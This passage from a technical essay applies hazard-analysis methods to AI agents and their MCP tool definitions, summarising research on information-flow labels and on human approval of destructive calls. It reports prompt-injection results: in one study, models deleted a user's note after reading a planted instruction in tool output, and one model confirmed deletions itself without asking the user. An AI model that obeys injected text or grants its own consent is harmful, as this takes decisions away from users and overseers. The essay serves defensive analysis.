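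They identify eight such failures, each of which an interface would need some particular feature to rule out.

| Failure | Example | What the interface would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent gets no reply to a payment and pays again | A way to recognize a repeated request |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded and closes the order | A reliable way to learn the outcome |
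| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never happened | A check of the outcome before the refund |
| Uncompensated residue | A canceled trip leaves a nonrefundable ticket | A declared way to undo the booking or hold it first |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before a manager rejects the hire | A preview, or a provisional step |
| Contaminated work | Invitations name a room that the agent later gives up | A record of which actions depend on others |
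| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible edits to one document | A rule for the order of changes |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it | Control over who sees an action, and when |

The first three arise because the agent does not know whether an earlier call worked. An interface record covers this under behavior on loss. For a tool, the equivalent of the fire command's sequence number is a unique key that marks two requests as the same request.

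MCP's annotations supply none of the eight features in full. The idempotence hint comes closest to the first, but it only indicates that repeating a call is safe and provides no key. Even a correct hint can mislead. Suppose an agent calls delete_record and gets no reply. An employee then restores the record under the same identifier, and the agent repeats the call. Both calls work as they should, but the second deletes the record the employee restored.

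Developers can add some of these features themselves, for example by including a key among a tool's inputs, but each agent then has to learn how that tool implements them. The November 2025 revision also added an experimental feature that lets a client check the status of a long task. The feature provides no way to undo a task, and the task's identifier can be lost before it reaches the client.

Trofimov and Novikov derived the eight failures from a model of how workflows interact with the outside world. They did not observe the failures in the 98,291 tools, and their work does not show how often agents pay twice or refund payments that never happened. The list is best used like guide words, to prompt an analyst examining a sequence of calls.

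### The case for prose

These gaps could suggest that tool definitions need more fields and less prose. But prose can hold information that no general schema is likely to anticipate, such as the purpose of a tool or an unusual condition on its use. A better description of delete_record would fill many of the empty rows in the earlier table:

> Permanently deletes one customer record and all its invoices. Use only after the customer has confirmed in writing that the account is closed. The backup period is in days. Deletion can take 20 seconds. If the call times out, check whether the record still exists before trying again.

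These five sentences cover side effects, a precondition, units, latency and behavior on loss. A language model can read them, whereas a launcher's processor can't interpret a paragraph in an ICD. So when a tool creates something that expires, such as a shopping basket, the Model Context Protocol advises developers to put the expiry rule in the tool's description, where the model will see it before creating the basket.

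Interface control documents also contain prose, for example to define which direction a bearing of zero points, so using prose is not a good reason to rank tool definitions below them.

The more important difference is that an ICD's wording is under change control, while one developer can write a tool description in a minute and then change the code without updating it. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that tracked 19,099 servers for almost 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in that time. Unchanged descriptions would be harmless if the code did not change either, but software in active use seldom goes long without changes.

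Some information works better in a field than in a sentence. Renaming the input from "keep_backup_for" to "backup_days" would put the unit in every call, where a programmer reviewing the server's code would also see it. A schema can enforce a maximum of 90, which a prose description cannot do. It is sensible to use fields for anything a computer can check and prose for the rest, and then to test both against the code.

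### Whether better descriptions improve tool use

Wang and colleagues also tested how descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. They formed ten groups of five servers, with all the servers in a group doing the same job, such as managing files or calendars. They improved only one server's description in each group, then gave gpt-4o-mini 100 requests per group.

The model chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. Wang and colleagues replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so the names could not have influenced the choice, and they report that the new descriptions did not differ significantly in length.

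This is good evidence that wording affects selection, but the size of the effect is less certain because the study does not report how often the model chose each server before the rewrite. If a server already had the best description in its group, the model might have preferred it from the start, and the improvement would be smaller than the comparison with 20% implies.

In another experiment, they varied one quality of the description at a time over 1,000 requests.

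| Quality | Selection rate with it | Selection rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear function and conditions for use | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The most useful improvement depended on the request. Stating the tool's function clearly helped most with brief requests such as "Read file", where it raised the selection rate by 14.2 percentage points. Completeness added 3.6 points for brief requests and 8.3 for detailed ones.

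The result for accuracy needs careful reading because the model could not see the code, and so could not tell an accurate description from a plausible false one. It must have responded to something else in the text, perhaps more precise wording about the inputs. A developer who invented equally precise details might gain the same advantage. Selection may even reward exaggeration, which would be troubling because overclaiming was the most common inconsistency that Shi and colleagues found.

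All five servers in each group did the same job, so the user gained little or nothing when the model picked the one with the better description. The experiments also did not measure whether the model, after choosing a tool, filled in the right values, completed the task or avoided an unwanted side effect. They used a single small model from 2024, and newer models may react differently.

A more useful safety test would give agents the same tasks and tools, once with the original descriptions and once with descriptions that engineers had corrected against the code. Researchers would count harmful actions as well as completed tasks. For delete_record, they could include requests in which the customer has not closed the account and see how often the agent deletes the record anyway.

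Such a test should use tools that people have deployed, because the tools in existing benchmarks can differ from them. Afsar compared his sample of deployed tools with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a popular test of tool use. After removing exact repeats, he found that 16.7% of the benchmark's tools closely resembled another tool in the set, compared with 2.8% of the deployed tools. The benchmark therefore tests an agent on a narrower range of descriptions than the agent is likely to meet in use.

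## Applying the procedure to an agent and its tools

A hypothetical office agent shows how much of the procedure works for language-model tools. The agent helps a user with customer accounts, and its model can call five tools: read mail, search files, update record, delete record and send mail. The delete tool has the short definition given earlier. All messages pass through the host, the application the user works in. The chart leaves out the host, as the air-defense chart left out the cables.

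| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **User** | Request | | | | | |
| 2 | Reply | **Model** | Call | Call | Call | Call | Call |
| 3 | | Emails | **Read mail** | | | | |
| 4 | | File text | | **Search files** | | | |
| 5 | | Changed record | | | **Update record** | | |
| 6 | | Confirmation | | | | **Delete record** | |
| 7 | | Confirmation | | | | | **Send mail** |

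Of the 42 off-diagonal cells, 12 show direct flows, all to or from the model. Ten of the blank cells are between the user and the tools, so the user can't stop a deletion directly and learns about it only from the model, much as the operator depended on the computer. The other 20 blank cells are between tools.

### The 20 tool-to-tool cells

These 20 blanks show that no tool sends anything directly to another, but one tool's output can still reach another through the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host adds each tool's result to the conversation history and gives the model the whole history before its next step. The model can then copy any part of that text into its next tool call. In the matrix calculation used for the air-defense chart, all 20 entries are 0 in *M* and 1 in *M*².

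The fire-control computer was also a hub, but its programmers chose which fields it forwards. A reviewer could confirm from the code that it can never pass a radar track as a missile number, but nobody can check a language model that way. Suppose a customer writes in an email that record 4417 looks like a duplicate. If the user then asks the agent to tidy up that customer's account, the model could copy 4417 into a delete call, even though the customer was mistaken. The read-mail tool would then have supplied the input for the delete-record tool, although the chart shows the cell between them as blank.

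The lack of a connection between two tools therefore does not justify a blank cell, just as the lack of a cable did not justify one for the radar and the launcher. Such a blank is justified only if something outside the model blocks the flow.

### Guide words for delete_record

Twelve flows and five guide words give 60 prompts. Ten of them concern delete_record, which has two flows, the call it receives and the result it returns. The table splits wrong values into detectable and undetectable ones, as before.

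| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Does the definition provide an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Omission | The call never reaches the server | In part: a label marks repeats as safe |
| Call | Commission | The model deletes a record that nobody asked it to delete | No, it has no preconditions |
| Call | Early | The call comes before the customer closes the account | No |
| Call | Late | The call comes after the user has changed their mind | No |
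| Call | Value, detectable | The call asks for a 400-day backup | Yes, the schema excludes it |
| Call | Value, undetectable | The call names another customer's record | No |
| Result | Omission | The reply is lost | In part: repeating is safe, but the agent can't look up the outcome |
| Result | Commission | A result arrives for a call that nobody made | No, but software normally matches results to calls |
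| Result | Early | "Deleted" arrives while the deletion is still in a queue | No |
| Result | Late | The deletion takes longer than the client waits | No |
| Result | Value, detectable | The result is neither true nor false | Yes, the schema excludes it |
| Result | Value, undetectable | The result is "true", but the customer's invoices remain | No |

The definition settles two of the twelve rows, both about the form of a message, and helps with two more. The analyst has to leave most of the other ten open and ask the developer, as with an ICD that has no latency limit. However, the author of a free tool may not be under contract to reply, as the launcher's maker is.

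### Descriptions that are also inputs

Unlike an ICD, a tool definition passes across the interface it describes, because the host includes it in the text it gives the model. Each of the five tool-to-model cells therefore carries a second flow, the definition. These five flows bring the total to 17 and add 25 prompts.

These extra flows can affect calls to other tools. If the developer of send mail adds "Use after every change to a customer record" to its description, the model may start to email customers after each update, even though nobody has changed the update tool. This is like an edit to the launcher's ICD changing the computer's software. A hostile author could also write a description to steer the model toward harmful calls. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their results, discussed below, don't show how to handle this danger.

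Second, a server's operator can change its tool definitions without the change notice, comment period and other parties' signatures that ICD practice requires. A hazard review of delete_record may therefore be out of date by the time the reviewer finishes it.

A host could restore some control by storing the tool definition that the company reviewed and refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. This is called pinning, and a digital signature can add proof of who published the tool. Neither measure ensures that the tool behaves as described. In tests reported in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), pinned and signed tools still disclosed protected data in 108 of 153 runs. The runs included deliberate attacks, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary tools.

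### Safety requirements from STPA

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to derive an agent's safety requirements and software outside the model to enforce them. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to Bob. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly.

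The analyst first lists what the people affected by the agent value, here the user and the other attendees, and restates each value as a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The analyst then looks for behavior that could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. For example, notification emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly notify the other attendees of every change.

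The next step is to make each requirement precise enough for software to enforce. The first becomes a rule about data: event details are private from anyone who isn't attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The second becomes a rule about order, which requires the agent to send one email to every attendee after each update. Each rule then goes into one or more of four tiers.

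| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | An email containing private event details |
| Mustlist | Requires the call | A notification after each update |
| Allowlist | Lets the call through without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email that might need to include a private detail |

The two rules can conflict. The agent chose the new meeting time because of the private appointment, so on a strict reading the new time derives from private data. The first rule would then block the email that the second requires. Doshi and colleagues let the user confirm or change privacy labels, which would resolve the conflict, but the user would have to answer another question.

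For the rules to work, the software has to know which data are private and which tools can send them out. Doshi and colleagues would have MCP require labels where it now has optional hints. Servers would provide at least three:

- *Capability*: whether the tool can read, write or execute.
- *Confidentiality*: whether the data are sensitive.
- *Trust*: whether the tool's output is verified.

A label can also have the value "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user.

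So far, Doshi and colleagues have built only a formal model of this design, in a language called Alloy. They used its analyzer to examine every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This is useful evidence that the rules are consistent and still let the agent do some tasks, but it isn't evidence about real tools, because the model assumes that its labels are correct. They leave the software that would intercept calls and the trials on real workflows to future work.

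Their version of STPA is also shorter than Leveson and Thomas's. The steps they describe leave out the control structure diagram and the four types of unsafe control action. The omitted steps might have prompted someone to ask, for instance, what happens if the calendar update fails after the emails have gone out.

### Which blank cells the labels restore

These labels come from information-flow control, a technique in which software labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data move. When the model combines two items, the result gets the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an email, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted.

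Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for tool calls. One allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

In the office agent, emails are untrusted because outsiders write them. Files are trusted but private, and so is the changed record that the update tool returns. The two confirmations are trusted and harmless. Suppose the company applies the first policy to all three tools that change or send something, and the second policy to send mail as well. The labels then have these effects on the cells that lead to those tools:

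| From | To update record | To delete record | To send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Search files | Open | Open | Blocked for outsiders |
| Update record | | Open | Blocked for outsiders |
| Delete record | Open | | Open |
| Send mail | Open | Open | |

Labels restore three of the 20 blanks completely and two more only for recipients who aren't allowed to read the data. Seven cells in the table stay open. A trusted file with an outdated record number could still lead to the wrong deletion. The eight cells that lead to the two reading tools also stay open, but calls to those tools don't change anything.

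The result depends heavily on how the company combines the policies. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same group, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a tool send data out if the call satisfies *either* policy. They wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. Under their rule, the agent could email a private file to an outsider as long as it had read nothing untrusted. The calendar leak would probably get through too, because the user had entered the appointment. A company worried about accidental disclosure would need to require that calls satisfy both policies.

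Where the software checks the labels also matters. In HCP, a system described in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a tool can return a reference to data instead of the text, and the software checks the label when the agent passes that reference to another tool. But once the model has read the text, it can retype it as an ordinary input, which by default has no label. In the tests, classified reads returned only references, which prevents this as long as the model can't get the text another way.

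None of the three labels helps with the rows left open for delete_record, because they don't cover units, time limits or whether the customer has closed the account.

### The cost of enforcing labels

A simple agent treats each of its actions as influenced by everything it has read. Once the agent has read one email, the first policy stops it from updating, deleting or sending anything, even if the user typed in the record number. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES to reduce this problem. It stores untrusted results under placeholder names, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. FIDES can also ask a separate model with no tools about the contents, and can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

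The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policies on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Workplace | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
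|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with a stronger model, o1. A company that now uses an unprotected agent would care more about the fall in task completion from 84% to 50%. Much of that loss is intentional. For example, many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

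The perfect score against attacks depends on good labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company would have to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

The policies also don't check whether a permitted action is sensible. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's subject line as untrusted. The model classified the transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the subject line. This did not violate any policy. Costa and colleagues also warn that their method does not cover indirect leaks. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something about the data.

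Kolluri and colleagues argue that measuring only task completion undervalues labels, because an agent without labels has to ask a person before every consequential call. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning and can also ask the user to approve a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the whole email once instead of each job. This is convenient, but a mistake in the seventh job gets no separate check.

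The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The middle column counts approvals across all the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues did not test their system with real people. They counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve them. They hope that people will review requests more carefully if there are fewer of them, but the experiment doesn't test that. They also point out that a policy check can replace human approval only as a defense against attacks, because it doesn't catch the model's own mistakes. For example, if the user asks the agent to delete Ann Smith's record and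 the model picks the wrong Ann Smith, the check will allow the call if all the data is trusted.

Labels become more restrictive over a long task. After an agent has read 20 files with different lists of readers, there may be nobody who is allowed to see its summary. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that the size of the system and the way designers distribute tools among its parts strongly affect how far labels spread. They also found that better design can't fully prevent label creep, so some process has to remove labels that data no longer need.

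One approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) reports a method that did this without letting any of 34 attack calls past an integrity policy. The method kept the necessary labels for almost all of the attack data it examined. A blank cell based on such an estimate means only that there is probably no influence, so the analyst should record the estimate's error rate in the worksheet.

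### Whether anyone asks before a deletion

The ten blank cells between the user and the tools could also hold a safeguard. The host can ask the user to confirm a call before forwarding it. The server can also ask, through a feature called elicitation, but only if the host relays the question. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require either side to ask. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the host or the server asks.

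For the servers, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program searched the code for tools that might be destructive. Two language models then classified 366 of these tools, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 269 destructive. The search program had missed most destructive tools, so Yao and colleagues listed all the tools in 40 of the repositories and corrected their estimates.

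| What the server does before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive, but does not ask | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58, but the models classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

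If the model can supply a confirmation itself, that confirmation is weak evidence of the user's consent. In live tests, one model confirmed the deletion in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without checking with the user. The user had requested the deletion, so this did no harm. But a server that receives "confirm: true" can't determine whether a person agreed, just as the launcher couldn't determine whether the operator had consented to a fire command.

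On the host side, Yao and colleagues traced the default settings of 41 open-source programs: 25 finished applications and 16 kits for building agents. All 16 kits and 16 of the applications lack an approval step by default. They then paired every sampled destructive tool with every host. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, the tool would run without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowers this to 47.5%, so the result depends a good deal on which hosts the study includes. These percentages are also shares of pairs, not of users, and some users will have changed the defaults.

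The study compares three ways to close the gap in the 25 applications.

| Change | Pairs without approval | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | Slightly more questions |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | The user is asked in 82.6% of pairs with a harmless tool, up from 32.5% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0% | 71.0% of pairs end in a refusal |

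Changing the hosts' defaults helps most, but it would produce so many needless questions that users could learn to click "yes" without reading. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that their developers labeled as safe, and it is an underestimate because the search program missed some tools. Some of the refusals in the last row are also unnecessary, because the user has already agreed when the host asked, but the server cannot detect this. Yao and colleagues suggest a way for hosts to declare that they obtain approval. A single-use consent code, like the one proposed for the launcher, would go further by tying each approval to a single call.

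The study also tested a flow from one tool to another. One tool listed the user's notes, and the text it returned included an instruction to delete a note that the user had not mentioned. Four of five inexpensive models deleted the note, in 479 of their 960 combined runs, and the fifth never did. On the N-squared chart, the cell for flow from the listing tool to the deleting tool would have been blank.

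### STPA for the organization around the agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method on a larger scale, to an AI company that uses an agent of uncertain trustworthiness for its own research. The system boundary encloses the whole company and excludes the internet. The control structure includes human teams and auditors as well as software. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one loss and one hazard through all four stages of STPA and examines four unsafe control actions in detail.

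Some of the causes he finds would never appear in a tool definition. For example, security staff might see good reason to shut down the agent but lack the authority to overrule research managers who want to finish a project. An analyst who charted only the model and its tools would miss this, because neither the security staff nor the managers would be on the diagonal.

The analysis covers a published scenario, not a working system, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He recommends a small pilot in which a company compares STPA's results with those of its current methods. He suggests using interface control documents to define what STPA passes to and receives from a company's other safety processes, such as its evaluations and safety cases, but he does not propose one between a model and its tools.

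### What a tool definition needs for a hazard review

To fill the open rows for delete_record, an analyst would need at least the following information.

| Information | Entry for delete_record | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| All effects, including those on other data | Also deletes invoices | Developer, with a tester who compares it with the code |
| Meaning and units of each input | Backup period in days | Developer and tester |
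| When the server refuses a call | The account is still open | Owner of the records |
| A request key and a way to look up the outcome | The same key never deletes twice | Server's operator |
| The longest time a call can take | 20 seconds | Server's operator |
| How to undo the action, and until when | Restore from the backup within 30 days | Server's operator |
| Conflicts with other tools | Do not update a record during deletion | Owner of the database |
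| Confidentiality and trust labels | Results are trusted and not sensitive | Owner of the data |
| Version, and notice of changes | Version 3, with 30 days' notice | Publisher |

The request key and the outcome lookup matter most when a reply is lost, because they help prevent failures like the double payment and the mistaken refund described earlier. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent without them can't avoid the risk by abandoning the task, which could leave an unwanted effect in place, or by waiting, which would not resolve whether the request took effect.

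Conflicts need their own entry because they arise between pairs of tools. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the result of an update and a deletion can depend on which comes first. Each tool's developer may not know that the other tool exists, so Trofimov and Novikov want conflicts declared for the shared resource. They also want a definition to distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. "Unknown" would serve the same purpose as "open" in an interface record.

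Even a complete definition can't give tools a capability they lack. If the company wants the agent either to both delete a record and send the customer a notice or to do neither, both tools need a way to prepare their actions and then commit them together.

Deciding whose labels to trust is harder. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself. For other tools, it could buy only from trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels first, and software might eventually check some labels against the code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer could justify less restrictive labels. A signature would identify who is responsible for a false statement, but someone still has to test the tool.

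The developer also can't supply everything in the table. The developer of a general-purpose delete tool doesn't know which customers' data are confidential or when the company deploying the agent allows a deletion. That company has to add this information, approve a fixed version of each tool definition, and repeat the review when a definition changes. Only that company sees all five tools together, so it also has to sign for the 20 cells between them.
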